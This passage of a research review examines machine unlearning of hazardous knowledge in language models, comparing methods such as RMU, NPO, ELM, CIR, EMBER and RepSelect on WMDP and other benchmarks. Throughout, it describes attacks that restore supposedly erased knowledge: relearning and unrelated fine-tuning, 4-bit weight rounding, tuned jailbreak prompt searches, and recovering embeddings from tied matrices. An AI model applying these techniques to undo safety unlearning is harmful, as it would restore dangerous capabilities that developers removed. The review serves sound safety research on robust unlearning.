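Łucki and colleagues also ran an experiment within a single method, RMU, keeping the model's weights fixed. They placed 24 prefixes optimised for the RMU model before WMDP questions and measured the model's accuracy and the perplexity of its answers under the original Zephyr-7B.

In the chat layout, prefixes that produced more fluent text also produced higher accuracy, but only up to about 40%. The most accurate prefixes did not give the most fluent text, and those that gave the most fluent text varied widely in accuracy. Some prefixes made the model converse normally but give confident wrong answers, while others recovered most of the lost accuracy even though the model still wrote nonsense. Fluent output was therefore a poor guide even to how much knowledge a prompt had made accessible in one model, let alone to how much the weights contained.

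RMU's output can also change from fluent to degenerate within one answer. When asked how to protect oneself from bacteria, the model began with sensible advice about washing hands, then misspelled "sanitizer" and soon collapsed into disconnected words and numbers. A tester who read only the first sentence would have judged the model fluent. The researchers suggest that each biological word the model writes triggers more of RMU's noise.

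### Twelve methods in three families

*LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, October 2025) is the most direct comparison of refusal-based methods with the rest. It sorts twelve methods into families and tests them on WMDP-Bio with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The "divergence-driven" family, which includes gradient difference and NPO, pushes the model's predictions away from the original ones. RMU, RR and TAR belong to a family that disturbs internal representations. The "rejection-based" family contains ELM, DPO and IDK+AP. IDK+AP trains the model to say "I don't know" while preserving normal answers to other questions.

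The unlearned models were fine-tuned in two ways. In-domain relearning used 100 steps on forget-set text. Unrelated fine-tuning used 250 steps on one of three other tasks: solving arithmetic problems, judging the sentiment of sentences, or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The unrelated tasks can't teach hazardous biology, so a substantial recovery after them is clearer evidence that the knowledge was still present than a recovery after in-domain relearning.

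Among methods without special protection against attacks, the divergence-driven family resisted in-domain relearning best. ELM and DPO did worse, as expected if fluent output is a sign of hidden knowledge, but so did RMU and RR. The order could reverse after unrelated fine-tuning, where NPO regained more multiple-choice accuracy than RMU. DPO was the most robust rejection-based method on the unrelated tasks, but not consistently in relearning.

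ELM and IDK+AP both aim for readable replies, but ELM had almost no resistance to jailbreak prompts, while IDK+AP kept almost all of its apparent forgetting. Their shared aim therefore cannot explain the difference.

Fan and colleagues suspect that the divergence-driven methods resist jailbreaks partly because they have damaged the model's ability to write. In one example, NPO answered a WMDP question by repeating "@nate" over and over. It had pushed the scores for all four option letters close to zero, so meaningless tokens scored highest. RMU had kept the letters among the likely tokens and changed their order, but its free-form answer was also nonsense. The NPO model scored 46% on MMLU, compared with 60% for RMU, so its resistance came with much more general damage.

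Storing the weights at lower precision gives another reason not to trust a broken model's low score. On questions about the Harry Potter books, NPO scored 2.1 out of 100 for knowledge it was supposed to forget, but 30.3 after its weights were rounded to 4 bits. Rounding adds no information about the books, so it had apparently undone small weight changes that kept the answers out of the output. RMU's score fell from 24.4 to 8.2, but its score on material it should have kept also fell by more than half. On WMDP, rounding changed neither method's accuracy by more than a point.

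### The same method on different models

*Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, a benchmark from August 2026, tests newer models but includes no method trained to refuse, so it can't settle whether fluent methods leave more hidden knowledge. It does show how much a single method's results can vary. The researchers made models unlearn facts from Wikidata, a public database, and measured the share of forgotten answers that came back.

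This table covers direct questions under two attacks, one that rounds the weights to 4 bits and one that repeats the important words of the question. PALU, a recent method, makes the model uncertain where a sensitive answer would begin.

| Method and attack | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (%) | Qwen3-14B (%) | Qwen3-32B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, rounding | 85.7 | 79.7 | 77.7 |
| Gradient ascent, repeated words | 51.9 | 8.6 | 95.0 |
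| NPO, rounding | 82.3 | 82.1 | 86.9 |
| NPO, repeated words | 30.9 | 25.3 | 34.1 |
| RMU, rounding | 59.2 | 27.6 | 17.9 |
| RMU, repeated words | 59.2 | 35.5 | 28.9 |
| PALU, rounding | 4.0 | 51.2 | 0.0 |
| PALU, repeated words | 0.9 | 41.2 | 18.5 |

In the repeated-words test, gradient ascent looks nearly secure on Qwen3-14B but nearly useless on Qwen3-32B. Rounding recovers more than three quarters of the answers that all three models forgot under gradient ascent. Since no refusals or fluent substitutes were involved, this recovery is clear evidence that methods without a fluency term can leave most of the facts in place.

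The benchmark's grader counts gibberish as a wrong answer, so the low leakage figures need careful interpretation. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model unlearned with PALU leaked at most 12.9% under any attack, but it scored only half as high as the original on a set of reasoning tasks. The RMU model kept 99.2% of the original's reasoning score but leaked far more. The researchers found no method that combined strong forgetting, resistance to recovery and intact reasoning.

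### Other differences that could explain the results

Methods that differ in fluency also differ in how strongly they unlearn. In the same benchmark, gradient ascent lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on direct questions by 72% of its original value, while RMU lowered it by only 22%. RMU's recovery rate is therefore measured on fewer facts, many of which RMU may have barely suppressed.

*Erase or Hide?* (2025) reduces this problem by starting every method from the same score. Its researchers applied gradient ascent, gradient difference, DPO, NPO and RMU to Llama-3.2-3B until each model answered none of the forget-set questions correctly. They then fine-tuned the models on 10% or 30% of the forgotten facts and tested them on the rest. The paper concludes that current methods achieve only "shallow alignment", and it doesn't single out DPO. Equal scores of zero don't guarantee that the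 unlearning was equally strong, since training may have stopped just as the answers disappeared under one method and continued past that point under another.

General damage to a model can either help or hinder the recovery of unlearned knowledge. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) applied the same fine-tuning attack to 50 unlearning runs and noted when the loss on the retain set first rose more than 0.1% above its starting value in each run. The attack usually reversed forgetting that happened after that point, while earlier forgetting held. This suggests that slight damage is a warning sign of reversible forgetting. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, found that severe damage could prevent recovery altogether. The two findings are compatible if mild disruption mostly hides knowledge and a full collapse leaves too little of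 the model for brief fine-tuning to repair. In that case, when two methods do unequal damage, the more damaging one can appear either easier or harder to reverse.

Tuning also makes a large difference. Che and colleagues' RMU version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 26% on WMDP-Bio, while Gandikota and colleagues' RMU version of the same base model lowered the score only to 46%. The two ELM versions differed less, at 24% and 32%. These gaps within a method are as large as many of the gaps between methods. Che and colleagues also tuned each method separately and chose the best version with a score that gives MT-Bench half the weight, so their selection favoured fluent models. They trained gradient difference, ELM and RR through small add-on matrices but changed the model's own weights for the other methods.

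Attackers can also put more effort into attacking one method than another, and a method that has been attacked less carefully may look safer than it is. An ordinary automatic search for prompts had failed on RMU, partly because RMU's noise disrupts the search. Łucki and colleagues adapted the search to that noise and raised accuracy from 29.9% to 53.9%.

### The comparison still missing

Training two models that differ only in a fluency term, then attacking both, would avoid most of these differences. If the term causes suppression, the model trained with it should recover more of the unlearned knowledge. No published experiment appears to have done this.

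Gandikota and colleagues came closest to this comparison by training ELM with and without its fluency loss. Their two Zephyr-7B models would make a good pair because they have similar WMDP-Bio scores but very different reverse perplexity. The published comparison covers test scores and text quality, but not recovery of the unlearned knowledge. Their larger models would be less useful because their text was about as good without the fluency loss.

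Huu-Tien and colleagues changed only the direction of the vector in an RMU-like method. Llama-3-8B refused 4.8% of a set of harmless instructions with a random vector and all of them with a vector associated with refusal. Because this change affects far more than the fluency of answers about the forget set, even a recovery test on both versions would not isolate the effect of fluency. *Unlearning That Lasts* compared different refusal wordings, but these are all fluent targets.

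The design is practical. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* trained RMU and another method with and without one added term, on two WMDP subjects and a set of historical dates, and ran a relearning attack on every version. General knowledge stayed comparable, and adding the term reduced recovery of the forgotten knowledge on all three datasets. That term was meant to make unlearning more robust, but the same procedure would work for a fluency loss. Fine-tuning both models in each pair on some of the forgotten facts and testing them on the rest would show whether the more fluent model had kept more of those facts.

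## Models that stay fluent and resist recovery

Comparing matched pairs of models would show whether rewarding fluency makes hidden knowledge more likely, but not whether a fluent model must contain hidden knowledge. TAR made a model resistant to fine-tuning, but the model no longer wrote coherently. It is still unknown whether a model can write normally and lack the facts both before and after a tester fine-tunes it. The surest way to build such a model is to keep the knowledge out of its weights from the start.

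### Filtering the training data

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes language models trained on data filtered to exclude text about biological threats. The researchers screened documents with a list of telltale terms and then a classifier, and pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. They saw no loss of ability on unrelated tasks.

The filtered models also resisted fine-tuning of up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times as well as models protected by methods applied after pretraining. In Che and colleagues' tests, by contrast, a single step on 64 harmless excerpts undid much of the unlearning for six of eight methods.

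A filtered model's training does not push it towards gibberish about biology, so it should write about the subject as fluently as about anything else it knows little about. It can also serve as a baseline for testing whether an unlearned model has kept its pretrained knowledge. Fine-tuning the filtered model on enough text about biological threats will raise its score, but it will be learning the material for the first time. An unlearned model that has lost the same knowledge should need about as much fine-tuning to reach the same score.

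Filtering uses less than 1% as much computation as training. But it only works before pretraining, so a developer who finds a problem in a finished model would have to train a new one. That makes filtering a poor fit for individual requests to erase personal data. *Deep Ignorance* also found that filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool.

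### Distilling an unlearned model

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used it in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* to test how much a model's outputs can reveal about its abilities.

In an idealised experiment, a model with an unwanted ability was trained to imitate a model that had never acquired it. The teacher was the reference model itself, so no unlearning loss based on outputs could have a better target. Yet a little fine-tuning brought the ability back. A student that started from random weights learned the teacher's behaviour without the hidden ability and was much harder to retrain.

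This is good experimental evidence that a model can satisfy an output loss with a switch. Both students learned to give the outputs of an ignorant model, but only the one whose starting weights included the ability still had it. A tester who read only the two models' text would have missed this difference.

Training a student from random weights costs a great deal, so Lee and colleagues also tried a partial reset, which they call UNDO. They first unlearn the ability with an ordinary method, then mix the resulting weights θ with random noise N:

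θ′ = (1 − α) · θ + α · β · N.

The constant β sets the size of the noise. At α = 0 the student starts from the unlearned weights, and at α = 1 it starts from noise alone. The student then learns to imitate the unlearned model. More noise destroys more of the hidden ability but also more of the student's other abilities, so this training takes longer.

On small language and arithmetic tasks, UNDO's strongest setting resisted fine-tuning as well as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. It used 60% to 80% as much computation as retraining and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. UNDO also made unlearning more robust on WMDP. However, 60% of the computation needed for pretraining is still far more than most developers would use for an unlearning request.

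Distillation also separates the quality of the text from whether the knowledge was removed. Two students that started from the same noise would presumably each copy their teacher's style, whether that was gibberish about biology or polite refusals. But the teacher's outputs can still carry information, because a student can also learn the teacher's habit of avoiding the true answer.

### Neurons that work against intact knowledge

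Most researchers try to edit existing weights, which takes far less compute than replacing them. Several recent papers explain why these edits are easy to reverse, and each proposes a remedy based on its explanation.

*Erase or Hide?* examines how individual neurons affect the probability of the answer a model should forget. For a neuron with activation h, it defines the influence on answer y to question x as

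A = h · ∂P(y | x)/∂h.

The derivative measures how much the answer's probability would change if the activation rose slightly. A is positive when the neuron makes the answer more likely and negative when it makes the answer less likely. If unlearning really removes the knowledge, the positive influences should shrink.

For the most part, the unlearning methods tested on Llama-3.2-3B instead left much of the positive influence in place and added new negative influence. As an invented example, suppose the neurons supporting an answer contribute +5 and unlearning makes other neurons contribute −6. The model no longer gives the answer, but fine-tuning that disturbs those other neurons will let the original ones produce it again.

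After gradient difference, the counteracting neurons appeared mainly in the parts of the attention layers that determine which earlier words the model uses. The researchers also used the logit lens to compare the true answer with a randomly chosen wrong one. In layers 18 to 27, the true answer scored higher only about 20% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A rate so far below chance shows that the model still held the information.

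The proposed remedy, SSIUU, adds a penalty to the gradient difference method. The penalty grows when a negative influence changes between training steps, which pushes the method to lower the answer's probability by weakening the neurons that support it.

The researchers then ran relearning attacks. FaithUn contains multiple-choice questions about celebrities, whom the model knows from pretraining. Before the attacks, every method in the table had reduced accuracy on the forget set to zero. The TOFU column shows word overlap with the true answers, which was 90.4% for the original model and between 14% and 20% after unlearning. "Unrelated data" means 1,000 examples of general instructions.

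| Method | FaithUn, after training on 10% of forget set (%) | FaithUn, after training on 30% (%) | FaithUn, after unrelated data (%) | TOFU, after training on 10% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.4 | 73.3 | 16.7 | 48.7 |
| Gradient difference | 48.1 | 54.8 | 33.3 | 45.4 |
| DPO | 31.6 | 46.7 | 15.3 | 87.4 |
| NPO | 18.3 | 18.8 | 18.6 | collapsed |
| RMU | 52.6 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 88.0 |
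| SSIUU | 14.8 | 14.3 | 13.3 | 31.8 |

On TOFU, models unlearned with DPO recovered nearly all of the removed knowledge, which fits the suspicion that fluent output is a sign of hidden knowledge. But models unlearned with RMU recovered just as much, and on FaithUn, models unlearned with gradient ascent regained more than those unlearned with DPO.

SSIUU did best, but its FaithUn scores don't show that the facts are gone. The questions have three options, and the test used only those that the unlearned model had answered wrongly. A model that had lost the facts and guessed afresh after fine-tuning would get about a third right. SSIUU's 14.8% is well below that, so the model may have kept giving the same wrong answers, the kind of rigidity that Pan and Wang suspected in RMU. The percentages also seem to be based on only about twenty questions. On Qwen-2.5, a second model, SSIUU's score rose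 from 4.8% after training on 10% of the forget set to 29.4% after training on 30%.

The tests for side effects covered other facts and general skills such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. SSIUU kept these scores close to the original model's, but the tests didn't measure how the unlearned model writes about the forgotten celebrities.

### Why damage makes forgetting reversible

*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* attributes the reversibility of unlearning to side effects on other knowledge. In its 50 unlearning runs, fine-tuning usually undid only the forgetting that came after the retain-set loss had risen by 0.1%.

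The paper illustrates the cause with a harmless fact. A training step that makes Llama-3.2-1B less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" has 84% as strong an effect on its likelihood of naming Madrid as the capital of Spain. A model can fail to say "Paris" because it has lost the link to France, or because it has become worse at understanding "capital" or at completing such sentences. An attacker's training data contains the same general patterns even when it covers entirely different facts, so fine-tuning on it repairs those patterns and restores the answer.

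CIR is designed to leave these shared patterns alone. Each weight update in a layer is a product of two lists of numbers, the layer's input activations and the gradients at its output. CIR finds the directions most common across the training texts and removes them from both lists before multiplying. The resulting update should be more specific to the facts in the forget set. The researchers combined this with a loss that pushes the outputs of the feed-forward blocks, where models are thought to store many facts, away from their original direction.

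*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* later tested CIR with several losses on Llama-3.1-8B. The attacker fine-tuned each unlearned model on 80% of the forgotten facts and tested it on the rest. For the WMDP questions, this fine-tuning ran for 100 passes. Before unlearning, the model scored 57.6% on the cybersecurity questions and 64.0% on the biology questions. "MLP breaking" is the loss on the feed-forward blocks, and "minor components" is the later paper's addition. The second column shows the increase in loss on ordinary Wikipedia text from unlearning cybersecurity.

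| Method | Rise in loss on Wikipedia text (%) | Cybersecurity after unlearning (%) | Cybersecurity after fine-tuning (%) | Biology after fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 50.3 | 25.1 | 57.0 | 69.0 |
| RMU | 20.7 | 28.7 | 54.6 | 49.8 |
| RMU + CIR | 0.6 | 28.0 | 50.5 | 47.6 |
| RMU + CIR + minor components | 0.6 | 31.7 | 43.3 | 39.5 |
| MLP breaking | 13.2 | 27.3 | 55.8 | 58.8 |
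| MLP breaking + CIR | 0.1 | 20.2 | 37.2 | 29.7 |
| MLP breaking + CIR + minor components | 0.1 | 25.9 | 31.6 | 26.4 |

Gradient ascent did the most damage to ordinary text, and the facts it hid were the easiest to recover. If the original loss was 2.5, a 50% rise would increase perplexity from about 12 to 43, a serious loss of quality. Yet fine-tuning brought the cybersecurity score back to within a point of the original. The two versions that combined the MLP-breaking loss with CIR barely affected ordinary text and had the lowest scores after fine-tuning.

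These results contradict the idea that broken text is a sign of deeper removal. A method can cause both damage and forgetting by disrupting general mechanisms that are easy to repair. Starting from a loss of 2.5, the 0.1% threshold is a rise in perplexity of about 0.25%, which a reader would not notice. If the pattern holds, a run that ends in general gibberish crossed that threshold into reversible forgetting long before the text looked wrong.

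The CIR researchers found the threshold by trial and error, choosing the highest value that fitted their runs, and unlearning can be robust well above it. In the later paper's test on historical dates, RMU with CIR raised the loss on Wikipedia text by 10%, a hundred times the threshold. Fine-tuning then raised accuracy on the dates only from 30.7% to 37.4%, compared with 68.4% for the original model. Low disruption also doesn't guarantee robustness. When RMU with CIR was used to unlearn cybersecurity, it raised the loss by only 0.6%, but most of the lost accuracy came back.

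The CIR researchers tested this more directly by letting their own method disrupt the model up to ten times as much. The probability of generating the forgotten answers kept falling, but accuracy after the fine-tuning attack hardly dropped, so the additional forgetting gave almost no extra protection against fine-tuning.

These measurements of damage all come from retain sets, Wikipedia text and general tests, not from prompts about the forgotten subject. MLP breaking deliberately disrupts how the model processes forget-set text, so a model that resists recovery could write well about everything else and still produce gibberish about viruses. The disruption result is therefore evidence against treating general damage as a sign of removal, but not against treating damage confined to the forgotten topic as one. RMU's original results are better evidence on that question, because cancelling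 two directions restored much of the biology knowledge that the model's gibberish had hidden.

### Changes in the small components

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* explains the same weakness more mathematically. It splits a model's activations on forget-set text into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. A few dominant components account for most of the variation and mostly carry patterns that many texts share, while the many minor components tend to be specific to particular texts.

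The researchers measured how far each component moved during unlearning and how far it moved back during fine-tuning. Every loss they tried mostly changed the dominant components, and fine-tuning often reversed more than 90% of the change in them. Changes to the minor components were smaller but lasted better. In a simplified model of training, they derive

share recovered ≈ 1 − exp(−c · σ² · T),

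where σ² is the variance along a component, T is the number of fine-tuning steps and c is a constant. Take c · T = 1. A dominant component with a variance of 3 recovers by 95%, and a minor one with a variance of 0.03 by only 3%.

The remedy is to remove the dominant components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, so that training has to act on the minor ones. This did little when added to RMU or MLP breaking alone. On the cybersecurity questions, it lowered RMU's accuracy after fine-tuning from 54.6% to 53.9%. It helped much more when combined with CIR, as the table shows. Removing the same number of middle-ranked or random components gave no such benefit, which supports the explanation.

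In the table, the version with minor components starts from a higher cybersecurity score than the version without them, so the researchers also compared models at nearly equal levels of forgetting. Fine-tuning then raised cybersecurity accuracy from about 24% to 38.9% without minor components and to 32.6% with them. Biology accuracy rose from about 23% to 29.6% without them and to 25.4% with them. The biology test has only about 29 held-out questions, so a four-point gap equals little more than one question. But the improvement also appeared on Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B.

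A method that doesn't rely on the diagnosis can also make unlearning robust. On the cybersecurity questions, the researchers combined MLP breaking and CIR with sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours solutions that small weight changes don't easily disrupt. Accuracy after fine-tuning was 28.5%, lower than the 31.6% with minor components.

A score of 26% after 100 passes over related facts is close to guessing and far better than earlier methods achieved, but it doesn't establish that the knowledge was removed. By the paper's formula, the minor component in the example would recover by 26% with ten times as many steps and by 95% with a hundred times as many, so the method would only delay recovery. The researchers argue that recovery would stall instead, because changes specific to one text average out when an attacker trains on others. Their argument concerns attackers who lack the forgotten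 facts, which is the right condition for testing removal, but the experiments stop at 100 passes.

The paper reports MMLU scores and the loss on Wikipedia text, and neither shows how the models write about the forgotten subjects.

### Editing the words themselves

Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, look for retained knowledge in a language model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it first turns tokens into. Most unlearning methods don't change these embeddings, and the one for "Hogwarts" may already carry a good deal of information about Harry Potter.

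Their method, EMBER, breaks the embeddings down into features that small groups of tokens share. It selects the features that belong to the concept and subtracts them:

new embedding = old embedding − δ · (sum of the concept's features in that token).

The constant δ sets the strength. For any one concept, EMBER edits at most 174 tokens, which is less than 0.14% of the vocabulary.

Suslik and colleagues tested it alone and combined with methods that edit later layers, on 18 concepts including Harry Potter, baseball and the Second World War. After erasure, they fine-tuned each model for two passes over paragraphs about the concept that did not contain the answers to the test questions. Before erasure, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 84.4% on these four-option questions and Gemma-2-2B-it 73.3%.

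| Method | Llama after erasure (%) | Llama after fine-tuning (%) | Gemma after erasure (%) | Gemma after fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 22.8 | 70 | 43.4 | 56 |
| RMU + EMBER | 22.2 | 47 | 29.9 | 47 |
| CRISP | 36.9 | 76 | 32.9 | 55 |
| CRISP + EMBER | 26.9 | 52 | 29.2 | 42 |
| SNMF + EMBER | 29.1 | 35 | 37.7 | 44 |

SNMF, a companion method, removes the concept's features from the weights of the feed-forward blocks. When it was combined with EMBER, each model regained only about 6 points.

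CRISP, Ashuach and colleagues' fluent method, includes a training term for coherent text about the concept, while RMU, a degenerate method, has none. In the rows without EMBER, CRISP scored 6 points higher than RMU on Llama after fine-tuning and 1 point lower on Gemma. But CRISP was already 14 points higher on Llama before fine-tuning, so the fluent method did not clearly hide more knowledge.

Suslik and colleagues checked the text more thoroughly than the other teams did. A language model graded replies to general instructions for fluency and for how well they followed the instruction. Adding EMBER lowered the average grade by at most 0.05, from original values of 1.95 and 1.96. The team also wrote prompts that used the edited tokens in contexts unrelated to the erased concept, and a language model judged whether the replies had changed.

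The models could still handle most words that have many uses outside the erased concept. After Harry Potter was erased, Gemma could still discuss Prince Harry, but it requested more context when asked for the main character in Harry Potter. After Valentine's Day was erased, Llama described the scent of a rose normally but fell into a repetitive loop when asked for a romantic film. Incoherent replies occurred mostly with words closely tied to the erased concept, including under methods that left the embeddings unchanged. The prompts were meant to avoid the erased concept, so they only approximate a test of fluency on the forget set. They show that a model can have a nearly perfect general score and still respond incoherently to words closely tied to the erased concept.

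The relearning results are impressive, but they can't show that the knowledge was removed. Used alone, EMBER leaves every layer after the embeddings unchanged, so any facts in those layers must still be there. Even so, in a test on five concepts with Llama, fine-tuning raised EMBER's score only from 40.8% to 52.6%. Either the embeddings held most of the knowledge, or the fine-tuning was too weak to reconnect the edited words to facts stored in later layers. The paper's Hermione example fits the second explanation. When asked who she is, the edited Gemma model called it "a very general question", as if it had not recognised the name.

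Part of the information is certainly still in Gemma's weights. Gemma normally uses the same matrix to read tokens and to choose the next one, but EMBER edits only the copy used for reading. Suslik and colleagues acknowledge that someone could recover the original embeddings from the other copy. They say most modern models keep separate matrices for the two jobs, which prevents this kind of recovery. EMBER also edits only English words, so the concept may remain accessible in other languages.

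### Avoiding the directions that an attacker restores

Lee and colleagues' imitation experiment casts doubt on whether unlearning can ever be robust when it starts from weights that contain the knowledge. *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) argues that it can be robust if the edit avoids the directions that fine-tuning tends to restore.

They compared the weight changes made by unlearning with those made by an attacker. On Llama-3.1-8B, they measured how much of each weight change fell within the 50 directions along which activations on hazardous biology texts vary most. This was 34% for the attacker's 50 steps of fine-tuning on the forget set and between 33% and 41% for four existing unlearning methods. The same 50 directions accounted for 36% of the variation in activations on harmless biology text. Existing methods therefore changed the model where it was most useful for other purposes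 and easiest to repair.

RepSelect puts only about 6% of its change there. It first trains a temporary add-on that makes the model express the unwanted material more strongly, which helps to locate it. It then computes the weight update for unlearning and finds the update's 512 strongest directions. Along each of these, it multiplies the update by

λ_min / λᵢ,

where λᵢ is the strength of direction i and λ_min is the strength of the weakest of the 512. A direction 100 times as strong as the weakest keeps only 1% of its size, and the weakest keeps all of it.

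Sondej and colleagues tested RepSelect on hazardous biology and cybersecurity, facts about real people, abusive replies and sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). They used three models, including the recent Qwen3.5-9B, and stopped each method once the model's predictions on Wikipedia text had drifted by a small fixed amount. They then fine-tuned the models for ten passes over related examples and measured the average probability of each token in held-out answers. RepSelect lowered this probability at least 4 times as much as the best rival method in all 15 combinations of model and dataset, with a median of 10 times as much.

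Part of that advantage comes from the strict limit on damage. NPO and RMU had barely unlearned anything on Llama's biology questions when they reached that limit, so an attack had little to reverse. On the abusive replies, the other methods did suppress the behaviour, but fine-tuning undid almost all of their effect. RepSelect reduced the probability of those replies by only about 13% per token. Sondej and colleagues point out that over a 50-token answer this leaves about 0.1% of the original probability. But that figure applies to one exact wording, and a model can express the same abuse in many other ways.

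The biology result is stronger. On Llama, fine-tuning raised the probability of the answer tokens only from 1.7% to 3.3%. An attack designed to concentrate its changes in the directions that RepSelect edits reached only 2.3%. Knowing how the defence worked didn't help this attacker, but an attack that does worse than ordinary fine-tuning is a poor guide to the worst case. Sondej and colleagues also chose every method's settings for their resistance to the fine-tuning attack, so a different attack might recover more.

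In the few-shot test, which places five solved examples before each question, RepSelect reduced Llama's accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 51.7% to 0.1%. If these were the usual four-choice questions, a score so far below chance suggests that the model either avoids the right answer or no longer replies in the expected format. The format is probably part of the explanation, because the original Qwen model also scored below chance, at 16.3%.

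Reading the model's replies would help to settle this. The paper checks quality mainly by drift on Wikipedia text and by MMLU accuracy, which stayed within 1 to 2 points of the original. It also scores free-form answers by counting the words they share with the true answer, but gibberish would do well on that measure of forgetting.

The attack also used far less fine-tuning than the filtered models received. Its biology data contained only 282 sentences. At a generous 50 tokens per sentence, ten passes come to about 140,000 tokens, roughly a two-thousandth of the 300 million used in *Deep Ignorance*. Giving a RepSelect model and a filtered model the same long fine-tuning would show whether the RepSelect model learns faster, and so whether it kept an advantage from its earlier training.
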